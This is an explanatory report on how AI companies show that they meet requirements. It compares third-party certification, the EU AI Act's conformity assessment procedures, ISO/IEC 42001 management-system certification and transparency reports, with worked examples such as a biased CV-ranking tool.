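# Third-party certification and transparency reports as ways of showing that AI complies with requirements

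## How a company shows that its AI meets a requirement

Conformity assessment means showing whether a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Its vocabulary was developed for manufactured goods, and the most familiar examples are still electrical appliances, toys and medical devices. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly have to show that they meet requirements too, partly because laws demand it and partly because customers ask before they buy. The two main ways to do this are to have an outside body examine the company or its system and issue a certificate or an audit opinion, or to publish a report about the company's own AI. Both work only if someone has first turned general requirements into criteria that a person can check.

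### From requirement to confidence

*Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a slide deck from the US standards agency NIST, presents the steps as questions. How should the thing perform? How do we know that it does? Who says so? Will it still perform that way next week?

A law, contract or voluntary commitment usually states a requirement in broad terms. For example, a law might forbid discrimination by hiring software. Nobody can check compliance until someone has decided which groups to compare, what data and measure to use, and how large a gap counts as a failure. A standard supplies these details. It is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus for repeated use. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) say that a standard's requirements should be objectively verifiable, and they prefer standards that specify performance rather than design.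 A standard for water pipes, for instance, can set the pressure a pipe must withstand and a test for it, and let the manufacturer choose between copper and steel.

A precise standard can still cover too little. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for a coffee pot's cord cannot assure buyers that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element may be dangerous. With AI, people disagree even about what the standard is for. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international working group, found that early AI governance standards either left the meaning of "responsible" AI open or defined it in detail that did not necessarily match what governments or the public wanted. The group concluded that governments must set the objectives first. That order seems right, because a certifier can only check requirements that somebody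 has written down.

The next step is to gather evidence. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes several ways to do this. Testing determines a characteristic of the thing being assessed by a set procedure. Inspection examines the thing and judges it against requirements, using professional judgement if necessary. An audit gathers relevant information and weighs it objectively to find how far the requirements are met. In AI, a test of a model is usually called an evaluation. The evaluator runs the model on chosen tasks or inputs and measures what it does. A score of 92% shows whether the model meets a requirement only once someone compares it with a threshold. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators set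 the acceptable range before they run the test.

Someone must then review the evidence, decide whether it is good enough, and issue a formal statement. The decision can go against the company. ISO notes that even a favourable statement carries no legal guarantee of its own.

A statement can also become outdated. Follow-up checks, which the trade calls surveillance, repeat some or all of the original work to keep the statement valid. Carnahan and Phelps describe surveillance as optional in some certification programmes. That is tolerable for a product that stays the same, but an AI vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, and a certificate without follow-up would then describe software that is no longer in use.

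### Who does the checking

A company that checks itself is the first party. ISO also counts an outside consultant as first party if the consultant works on the company's behalf and under its control. The second party is a customer or someone who represents users, and ISO includes regulators in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user, though Merkel cautions that third parties do have a financial interest in the assessment itself. ISO defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so a certifier could be independent without being impartial.

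A formal statement that a product meets a requirement is called a declaration when the company itself (the first party) issues it, and a certification when a third party does. Declarations are by far the more common for products worldwide, according to Merkel. Carnahan and Phelps say they are generally suitable when the consequences of a failure are small, penalties for selling a non-conforming product are adequate, or someone can take the product off the market. An AI tool that tidies up meeting notes probably fits those conditions, but one that decides who gets an interview is a harder case.

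Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. It is voluntary in many markets, and ISO, which does not certify anyone itself, warns that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies, divides the system into five levels, from the rules for accreditation bodies at the top to the AI product or organisation at the bottom. Each level gets its credibility from the one above. At the top, Carnahan and Phelps explain, accreditation bodies make a first-party declaration that they conform to the standard that governs them, and peers from other bodies may assess them to raise confidence.

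### How standards, audits and certificates relate

*AI assessments*, a policy paper from the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, observed that policy texts on AI use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "conformity assessment" interchangeably, and that some people stretch "audit" to cover investigative journalism. Bogen thinks the confusion is harmful because people come to the same exercise with different expectations.

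A standard sets criteria, and an audit is one way to check compliance with them. An audit may use evaluations as part of its evidence, and it can result in a certificate, a list of faults, or an opinion for a regulator. An evaluation can also be done without applying a standard or leading to a certificate, as when a researcher measures how often a chatbot invents legal cases.

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since authorities must now disprove conformity. A company does not need a certificate to claim the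 presumption.

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". In late 2026 the standards cover little. The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, sets out a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the presumption took effect in October 2026. The other standards were still in development that month, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A vendor that follows EN 18286 therefore gains the presumption for its quality management, but not for the accuracy of its software or the quality of its training data.

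### What an assessor can assess

ISO lists many things that can be assessed, including materials and individual people. The three that matter most for AI companies are products, management systems and claims.

A product assessment checks whether a particular system meets requirements, and its finding applies to that system. Carnahan and Phelps note that inspection generally shows the conformity only of the items inspected, or of the batch that supplied the sample. A software version is comparable to a batch, so Bogen wants auditors to disclose which version they examined.

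A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known management system standard for AI, and ISO 9001 is a much older one for quality in general. People have misread ISO 9001 certificates often enough that ISO, which publishes the standard, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association of accreditation bodies, issued a joint statement on what the certificates mean. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* says that a certificate should give confidence in an organisation's ability to consistently turn out products that meet requirements, but does not imply that the products are superior or have themselves been certified.

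The European technical report draws on medical devices to give a good reason for assessing the organisation, even though the product is what affects people. Under the EU's older rules, assessors expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system, because software has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Assessors had to examine how the maker developed the software and monitored it after release instead. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to AI. But a sound process is only indirect evidence about the product, and an organisation with excellent procedures can still release a bad model. A product certificate earned this year is also no evidence of how the company will build the next version.

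A claim is narrower than a certificate or a transparency report. ISO distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An assessor could verify the claim "Our model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in this test". But the company chooses the test, the period and the definition of "dangerous" when it words the claim, and verification confirms only that the claim is true as worded.

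### Transparency reports

In a transparency report, a company publishes facts about its AI, its risk assessments and its safeguards. Developers of large models commonly issue these reports as system cards or model cards. Some US states now require certain disclosures by law, but the company chooses what other evidence to include.

A transparency report is looser than a declaration of conformity. As Merkel summarises the international standard for declarations, the document has to identify who issues it, what it covers, which requirements the company says it meets, and who signs. A system card may describe twenty tests without naming a requirement for any of them. No assessor has judged whether the system complies, so readers have to judge for themselves. This is more work for them, but it is also the attraction, because readers of a certificate have to trust the certifier and typically see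 little of the evidence. Merkel notes that once a statement is public, others can verify or challenge it. Rivals, journalists and rejected applicants can read the same report as the regulator.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retail chain is thinking of buying software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The vendor could offer the chain any of the following.

| Route | What the vendor gives an assessor | What it publishes | What the retail chain learns |
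|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of the software | The current version or its outputs; past rankings with applicants' sex and ethnicity; notes on intended use | The audit results, or a summary | How that version treated those applicants |
| Certificate for the management system | Policies, risk assessments, complaint records, access to responsible staff | The certificate and its scope | The vendor has a working routine for finding and correcting faults |
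| Verified claim | The exact wording and the records behind it | The claim, with the assessor's statement | That one statement is true |
| Transparency report | Nothing, as there is no assessor | Purpose, data sources, selected test results, known weaknesses, safeguards | What the vendor decided to tell, often in more detail than a certificate offers |

Say the auditor finds that the software shortlisted 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so women were shortlisted at three quarters of the men's rate. The auditor might report only these figures or, if a law or standard sets a limit, also say whether the software meets it. Either way, the chain doesn't learn how the software will treat its own applicants, whose CVs may be quite different from those in the audit, or whether the top-ranked applicants turn out to be good at the job.

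The other documents need not reveal the gap. The vendor could find the gap, record it, assign someone to work on it, and still hold a valid management-system certificate. It could truthfully claim to have tested every release for bias. Its transparency report could give one accuracy figure for all applicants and leave out the rates by sex. Each document would be accurate, but a buyer would be wrong to take any of them as proof that the rankings are fair.

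The vendor also faces different legal requirements in different places. New York City's Local Law 144, in ACCA and EY's summary, calls for an independent third party to calculate selection or scoring rates across groups such as race, ethnicity and sex. Colorado and Illinois measure bias differently. The EU treats hiring software as high-risk, but *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the vendor assesses itself under Article 43 of the Act. When those rules apply from December 2027, the vendor will examine its own quality management and technical documentation, whereas New York requires an outsider to examine results.

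### Four views on what to rely on

People who want AI companies to prove their compliance disagree about whether the main proof should be third-party certification or transparency reports. Some favour certification because an independent body checks every company against the same criteria, and buyers who lack the time or skill to judge for themselves can rely on the result. These supporters disagree about whether to certify products or management systems.

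Others would put disclosure first. If companies publish what they know about their models, many readers can look for errors, and nobody has to wait for a finished standard. A third group thinks both approaches give the company too much control, since it may choose who certifies it and what evidence it discloses. This group wants laws that require independent audits and give auditors the access they need.

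The last view is that government should test the most capable systems, because only the state has the authority and, for some risks, the secret information to do so. Others would delay binding requirements because they doubt that anyone can yet measure AI well enough to write criteria worth enforcing.

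## The case for certifying AI products: the European Union's system

The EU's AI Act is the main working model for people who want to certify AI product by product. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, bars AI systems it treats as high-risk from the market until someone has assessed them against a fixed set of requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

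The case for certifying AI products is based on the EU's long experience of regulating lifts, toys, gas appliances and medical devices this way. Since 2008, many of these laws have shared a template, the New Legislative Framework. Under it, a law sets out what a product must achieve, standards bodies supply the technical detail, and the manufacturer follows one of several set procedures before putting the CE mark on the product. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, say the framework aims for a high level of product safety and a single market without friction.

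Companies benefit because they know their obligations before they sell anything. Under liability law alone, a company might learn in court, after someone had been hurt, that it had tested too little. CEN-CENELEC says that harmonised standards also create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, can go to a notified body in any member state, and the result counts in all 27. The public benefits because the assessment takes place before the system can harm anyone.

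### Which systems need an assessment

An AI system is high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The second is when it serves a use listed in Annex III, where the uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

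A provider whose system appears in Annex III can still decide that it is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. The provider must then record its reasons and register the system, but no assessment follows. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the vendor of CV-ranking software could not use it. Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, can overrule a provider's classification. A provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules faces a fine under Article 80, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

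A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these requirements into questions for providers, starting with whether they have a risk management system. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system.

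### Article 43 step by step

The European Commission's text of *Article 43* sets out who assesses a high-risk system. It begins with biometric systems, such as face recognition. If the provider has applied harmonised standards in full, it may either check its own system or go to a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must go to a notified body. Common specifications, which the Commission can write when standards are missing, count in the same way as standards.

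In the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. A company that sells software for hiring, marking exams or scoring loan applicants needs no third party, whether or not harmonised standards exist. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and Annex VI requires three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. A buyer can tell whether a notified body certified the system by checking for that body's identification number beside the CE mark.

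The CV-ranking vendor, whose software favoured men, would have to decide for itself whether it had dealt adequately with bias. The Act requires it to look for bias and take steps against it. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, allows it to process sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity for this purpose if other data would not be enough. But the Act sets no maximum gap in results between groups, and no outsider has to see the figures before the software goes on sale.

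Regulated products follow the assessment procedure in their own sector's law. For example, a company that makes a scanner whose software looks for tumours goes to the notified body that would have assessed the scanner anyway, and that body also checks compliance with the AI Act's requirements. Some sector laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A system that is both a regulated product and an Annex III use follows the product procedure.

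| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, harmonised standards applied in full | Annex VI or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Face recognition, standards missing or applied in part | Annex VII | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, exam marking, credit scoring | Annex VI | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical scanner with AI | Medical device procedure, with AI checks added | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
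| Toy with AI as a safety component | Toy procedure, with AI requirements added | Not if harmonised standards cover both sets of requirements | 2 August 2028 |

A substantial modification triggers a new assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception is practical, since nobody could reassess such a system every day, but a loosely worded plan might cover much of the system's later drift.

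Article 43 also lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Supporters of product certification can therefore treat self-assessment as a starting point. But the Commission will have little evidence about how well self-assessment works until providers have used it for some time, and they do not have to start until December 2027.

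### A biometric system with and without standards

Suppose a company sells face recognition to football clubs, which use it to spot banned fans at the gate, and plans to launch a new system in January 2028. If by then the Commission has cited harmonised standards for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the company has followed them all in full, it can assess its own system. If the cybersecurity standard is still missing, or the company has followed only part of the one on risk management, a notified body must assess the system.

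EN 18286, so far the only harmonised standard, would not help the company avoid using a notified body. It covers quality management, but the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If the rules applied today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body.

As more standards are published, the Act will require fewer outside assessments of biometric systems. This makes sense if the notified body's main job is to judge unusual solutions that no agreed standard covers, but less sense if the aim is to have an outsider check that the company followed the standard.

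If the company makes a system for police, immigration or asylum authorities that must be assessed by a notified body, a market surveillance authority acts as that body. If the company builds its system on a general-purpose model that it also developed, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the company pays that body directly.

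### From designation to withdrawal

A certifier seeking this work applies to the notifying authority in its member state. It must describe its field using codes from Annex XIV, which the Omnibus also added. To assess the football clubs' system, it would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning that processes images and video. Generative AI has its own code. Agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, shares a catch-all code with other emerging technologies, so it is hard to tell from that code what a body holding it can assess.

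The authority then checks the applicant's independence, staff and competence. Accreditation is the preferred way to prove competence. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies recommends accrediting these assessors under the standard for product certifiers, not the one for auditors of management systems, because they must examine technical documentation as well as quality management. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The applicant can start work if none of them objects in time.

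Certifiers that already assess products such as lifts or medical devices can make a single application for designation under both the AI Act and their sector's law, where that law provides for it. The Omnibus also lets them assess AI in those products under their existing designation for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Because the AI requirements for products start only in August 2028, this temporary permission mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment.

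The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets out the assessment procedure. The provider applies to a notified body for an assessment of its quality management system and, separately, of the technical documentation for each AI system. With each application, it must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body, so it cannot apply to several at once and choose the most favourable result.

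The notified body examines the quality management system against Article 17 and gives a reasoned decision. It then examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data that the provider used to train, validate and test the system. It can demand more evidence or more tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it must give reasons for its request. This restriction protects trade secrets, but it also means that a body can certify a system without examining the model's internals.

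If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the assessment's conclusions and any conditions. If it fails, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. When the training data caused the failure, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, which for a large model could cost far more than the assessment.

After certification, the provider must tell the body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The body then either approves the change in a supplement to the certificate or requires a new assessment. It also carries out periodic audits, for which the provider must give it access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. The body may also retest a certified system. Annex VII does not specify how often the audits must happen. Under Article 44 of the Act, a certificate lasts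 at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product, unless the body renews it after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets.

Regulators can still act against a system that has a valid certificate. In Osborne Clarke's text, a market surveillance authority that finds a breach must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, the authority must also require the company to remove the risk if a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. These powers extend to systems that providers assessed themselves, and anyone can complain, so a rejected job applicant can go to the regulator even if no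 notified body has examined the software. How much this protects people depends on whether regulators have the staff to follow up complaints.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

CEN-CENELEC adopted the standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

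Article 17, which the standard supports, requires written policies and procedures on matters such as design control, testing, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and staff responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC says the standard gives companies a concrete framework for these, with requirements on governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle. The standard applies in every sector. An assessor using it to examine the CV-ranking vendor might ask who can approve a new version of the software and which tests it must pass first. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

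The planned standards on the requirements for AI systems themselves are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC sent *AI Risk Management* (2026) to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Drafts of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), whose first part deals with logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, were circulating in July.

Another draft standard, prEN 18285, covers the assessment procedure. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expects it to set out the phases of an assessment and the kinds of evidence needed for each requirement, so that notified bodies work consistently. Private organisations write all these standards, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), called for more openness about the process.

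### Why the EU postponed the rules

The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. In the recitals, the legislators attributed the postponement to late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their regulators and their arrangements for conformity assessment. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

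These delays make each other worse. Without standards, every biometric provider needs a notified body while member states are still setting up the system for designating these bodies. Each body would also have to decide for itself how much accuracy is enough, so two bodies could reach different verdicts on similar systems. The recitals do not include a count of designated bodies, so it is hard to judge how severe the shortage was, but the legislators were concerned enough about the pace of designation to introduce the single application in the same law.

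The change of date also exempts more systems. Under Article 111, a system that is on the market when the rules start needs no assessment unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital, a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy by 1 December 2027 can go on selling copies of the same design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private users have no such deadline. Software that the vendor keeps redesigning may soon lose the exemption, but a bank's credit-scoring model that hardly changes could keep it for years.

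The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, although the recitals state that the Commission should have them and other guidance in place in time. If the remaining standards are delayed again, providers of hiring software will have to assess themselves against broad legal wording, and biometric providers will all need a notified body at the same time.

### Do borrowed procedures suit AI?

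Even once its standards are finished, the system might miss some of the risks it is meant to control. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the procedures that providers can use under the AI Act and the product laws it draws on. They concluded that these laws are often wrong about the risks of AI, and that many of their procedures are poorly suited to assessing AI.

The first problem is how the Act classifies products. It treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the sector's law already requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the Act, and they sort products by features such as the size of a boat or how invasive a medical device is. Adding AI can therefore make a product more dangerous without moving it into a class that requires third-party assessment. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, raised this problem in 2021. Its members stand to gain from more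 compulsory testing, but the Act's own recitals also state that sector laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

The gap is clearest for custom-made medical devices. Software built for a single patient might advise doctors on a treatment where a mistake could be fatal. Device law puts such software in class III, its highest risk class, but exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are class III implants. The AI Act therefore does not count the software as high-risk, so its maker avoids both outside assessment and the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make.

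Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that procedures designed for physical goods can find the faults of AI. In one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then makes sure that the rest of its production matches. This suits a gas boiler, where a bad weld in one unit is dangerous. Copies of a program are identical, and faults are more likely to come from the training data or to appear in use, for instance when a system learns from its own skewed results and becomes more biased. They therefore argue that an assessor must examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour, and must return while the system is in use. Several of the borrowed procedures required no audit of quality management and no follow-up.

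Their article warned that under the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, some assessors would look only at the organisation and never at the AI. The proposal would have added an assessment of quality management to these procedures but removed the checks on technical documentation. The final version adds both the quality management assessment and the periodic audits from Annex VII, and it keeps the notified body's rights to inspect data, demand tests and, as a last resort, examine the model. This meets most of the objection for products that go to a notified body, but systems under internal control still have no equivalent of the periodic audits.

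The argument for borrowing existing assessment systems is that separate AI assessments would make manufacturers pay twice for overlapping work. The Commission already aimed to avoid duplicate assessments in a 2020 white paper, before it drafted the Act. The maker of the tumour-detecting scanner can keep one quality management system and one notified body, which already understands what a missed tumour means for a patient. A specialist AI assessor might know more about models but less about medicine. The Omnibus goes further by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent rules in a sector's law can replace requirements of the AI Act, provided overall protection does not fall.

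Avoiding duplication is a good reason to combine assessments, but it does not explain why an old product class should decide whether the AI requirements apply. The legislators could have kept the single assessment and still treated AI as high-risk wherever its failure could seriously injure someone. EU machinery law already has a rule of this kind, which requires third-party assessment of machinery in which self-evolving machine-learning software performs a safety function, whatever class the machine would otherwise belong to. Most of the other sector laws that Jacobs and colleagues examined have no comparable rule.

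## The case for certifying management systems: ISO/IEC 42001

Under the EU's system, a high-risk product that changes substantially must be assessed again. This is awkward for AI because developers release several models a year, and vendors who build on those models often switch between them. A company's routines for approving, testing and correcting its software change much more slowly. Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, therefore want to certify how a company manages its AI.

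Canada's accreditation body made this argument when it accredited its first certifier for the standard. In *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, Sartoretto (2025) explained that the standard requires policy, roles and risk controls "instead of assessing a single tool". Oracle, which holds a certificate and helped develop the standard, wants companies to replace ad hoc checklists with a repeatable system that keeps pace with technology and regulation.

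A certificate could also save buyers work, because one audit can serve all of a vendor's customers. Without it, a vendor with 300 corporate customers might have to answer 300 questionnaires about who approves its models and how it handles complaints, and each customer would have to take the answers on trust. Anaplan, which sells planning software, points out that any vendor can call itself transparent and accountable, but fewer can show an independently audited system. Both companies sell to businesses, so their enthusiasm is better evidence that a certificate helps sales than that it makes AI safer.

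### What the standard requires

A company starts by defining the scope of its management system, meaning the activities, products and parts of the organisation that the system covers. It then assesses the risks of its AI and, separately, the effects its AI could have on individuals and society. These can differ a lot. For example, biased CV-ranking software might seriously harm rejected applicants while having little effect on its vendor.

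Next, the company chooses its controls, which are measures that reduce risk, such as a rule that nobody may release a model without a recorded bias test. Annex A of the standard lists controls to consider, including a group on data. The company's statement of applicability records which of them it applies and why it leaves out any others. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified companies may therefore work quite differently, and a buyer would need both statements to see how they differ.

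The company must also check itself. Internal auditors examine whether staff follow the system, senior managers review the results, and the company has to correct each failure and deal with its cause. Suppose the CV-ranking vendor's internal auditor finds that engineers shipped a release without testing it for bias. The vendor would correct the failure by running the test, and might deal with the cause by changing its release software to block any version without a test result. But the standard sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's selection rates, so the vendor has to choose its own.

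### From application to yearly surveillance

Certifiers of every kind of management system work under a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifying AI management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both in a checklist for certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

An applicant tells the certifier what scope it wants and whether a consultant helped to build its management system. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI, which makes it harder for the applicant to leave out those that would reflect badly on it. The applicant must also report anything it will not show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier cannot audit the system adequately without this material, the audit cannot take place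 until the two sides agree on access.

Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors study the AI policy, the risk assessment and the design of the management system, and report on whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch them work and read records, partly to check whether the company follows its own rules. They usually do this on site, though they may do some of it remotely. They work from samples, so at the CV-ranking vendor they might pick five of the past year's thirty releases and ask for the bias test for each.

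The auditors record every failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity, along with the evidence for it, but they may not suggest a cause or a solution. The certifier must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certifier cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification. The audit report goes to the client and is confidential, so a buyer normally sees only the certificate.

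The certificate lasts three years. The certifier must carry out a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year, the first within 12 months of its certification decision, and must complete a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they must include complaints, changes, the company's internal audits and its response to earlier nonconformities. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification for four named AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

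Between visits, the client must promptly report changes that may affect whether its management system still meets the standard. NABCB's examples include new owners, key managers and sites, and major changes to the system itself, but not the release of a new model. A company could therefore release several models between two visits without telling its certifier, as long as it managed them all the same way. Supporters of the standard have to accept this, because they argue that the routines matter more than any one release.

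### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 because auditors need specialised knowledge to judge how a company manages AI. AWS already had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by then.

According to NABCB, each auditor now needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience with AI systems. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training and have recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality and bias, and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

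One year of AI experience is not much for someone who has to judge a leading developer's safety tests. Certifiers can add technical experts to the team, but these experts may only advise the auditors. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period that runs until 2027, three information security audits are enough, so the person leading an AI audit today may never have taken part in one.

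The general standard already barred certifiers from providing management system consultancy or internal audits to their clients. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not avoid the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. It may still teach public courses and point out where a client could improve, as long as it recommends no specific solution. These rules prevent certifiers from auditing their own work, but the client still pays for the audit.

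### What one certificate covers

Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells AI agents and other software for automating office work, publishes its full certificate. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) runs from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. It covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including products that use its own models and models it gets through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. For those outside models, the certificate can only cover how Automation Anywhere manages its use of them, because their developers are not part of the certified organisation.

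The scope also specifies cloud hosting that Automation Anywhere manages, so a customer that runs the software on its own servers should ask whether the certificate applies. The certificate lists only one location, the company's headquarters in San Jose. It lists departments there such as legal, procurement and customer support as "restricted inclusions", without explaining the term.

The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but not its contents, so a reader cannot tell which controls the company left out. It contains no audit findings, test results or model versions. A-LIGN also says the certificate does not imply that any product or service is certified. The text mentions an accreditation mark without naming the accreditation body, and misprints the number of the standard for certifiers as 170201-1. A careful buyer would ask A-LIGN who accredited it, and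 ask Automation Anywhere for the statement of applicability.

Other companies announce these details piecemeal. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, named Schellman as its certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US body, as Schellman's accreditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) omits both the scope and the certifier. Anthropic's support article about its commercial products lists the certification and sends users of its consumer products elsewhere. This suggests a limited scope but does not prove it. Buyers can check the certificate on the company's Trust Center.

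The product names in a certificate's scope matter because a large company may have only some of its AI certified. Microsoft (2025) announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Business Chat, and Google's covers its cloud platform, Workspace and the Gemini app. A customer buying a different Microsoft product can't assume that Microsoft's certificate covers it.

### How many companies have one?

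There appears to be no official worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey would be the natural place for one, but Global STD's summary of the results, *ISO Survey 2024*, lists 16 standards and does not include ISO/IEC 42001.

The survey does cover ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for managing information security. It counted 96,709 valid certificates in 2024, up from 47,291 in 2023. Better reporting probably explains much of the increase, since certificates for ISO 9001, a long-established standard, rose by 76% in the same year and those for occupational health and safety nearly tripled. The figures come from IAF CertSearch, a database of accredited certificates, and Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, credits a new rule that made certifiers upload their records. The database is still incomplete. Germany's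 accreditation body, DAkkS, does not enforce the rule and warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that voluntary uploads may even be unlawful. Any future count of AI certificates from this database would have to be read with the same caution.

Surveys of companies are an even less reliable guide to certification. The British standards body BSI (2026), which also sells certification, reported that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can do that without hiring an auditor.

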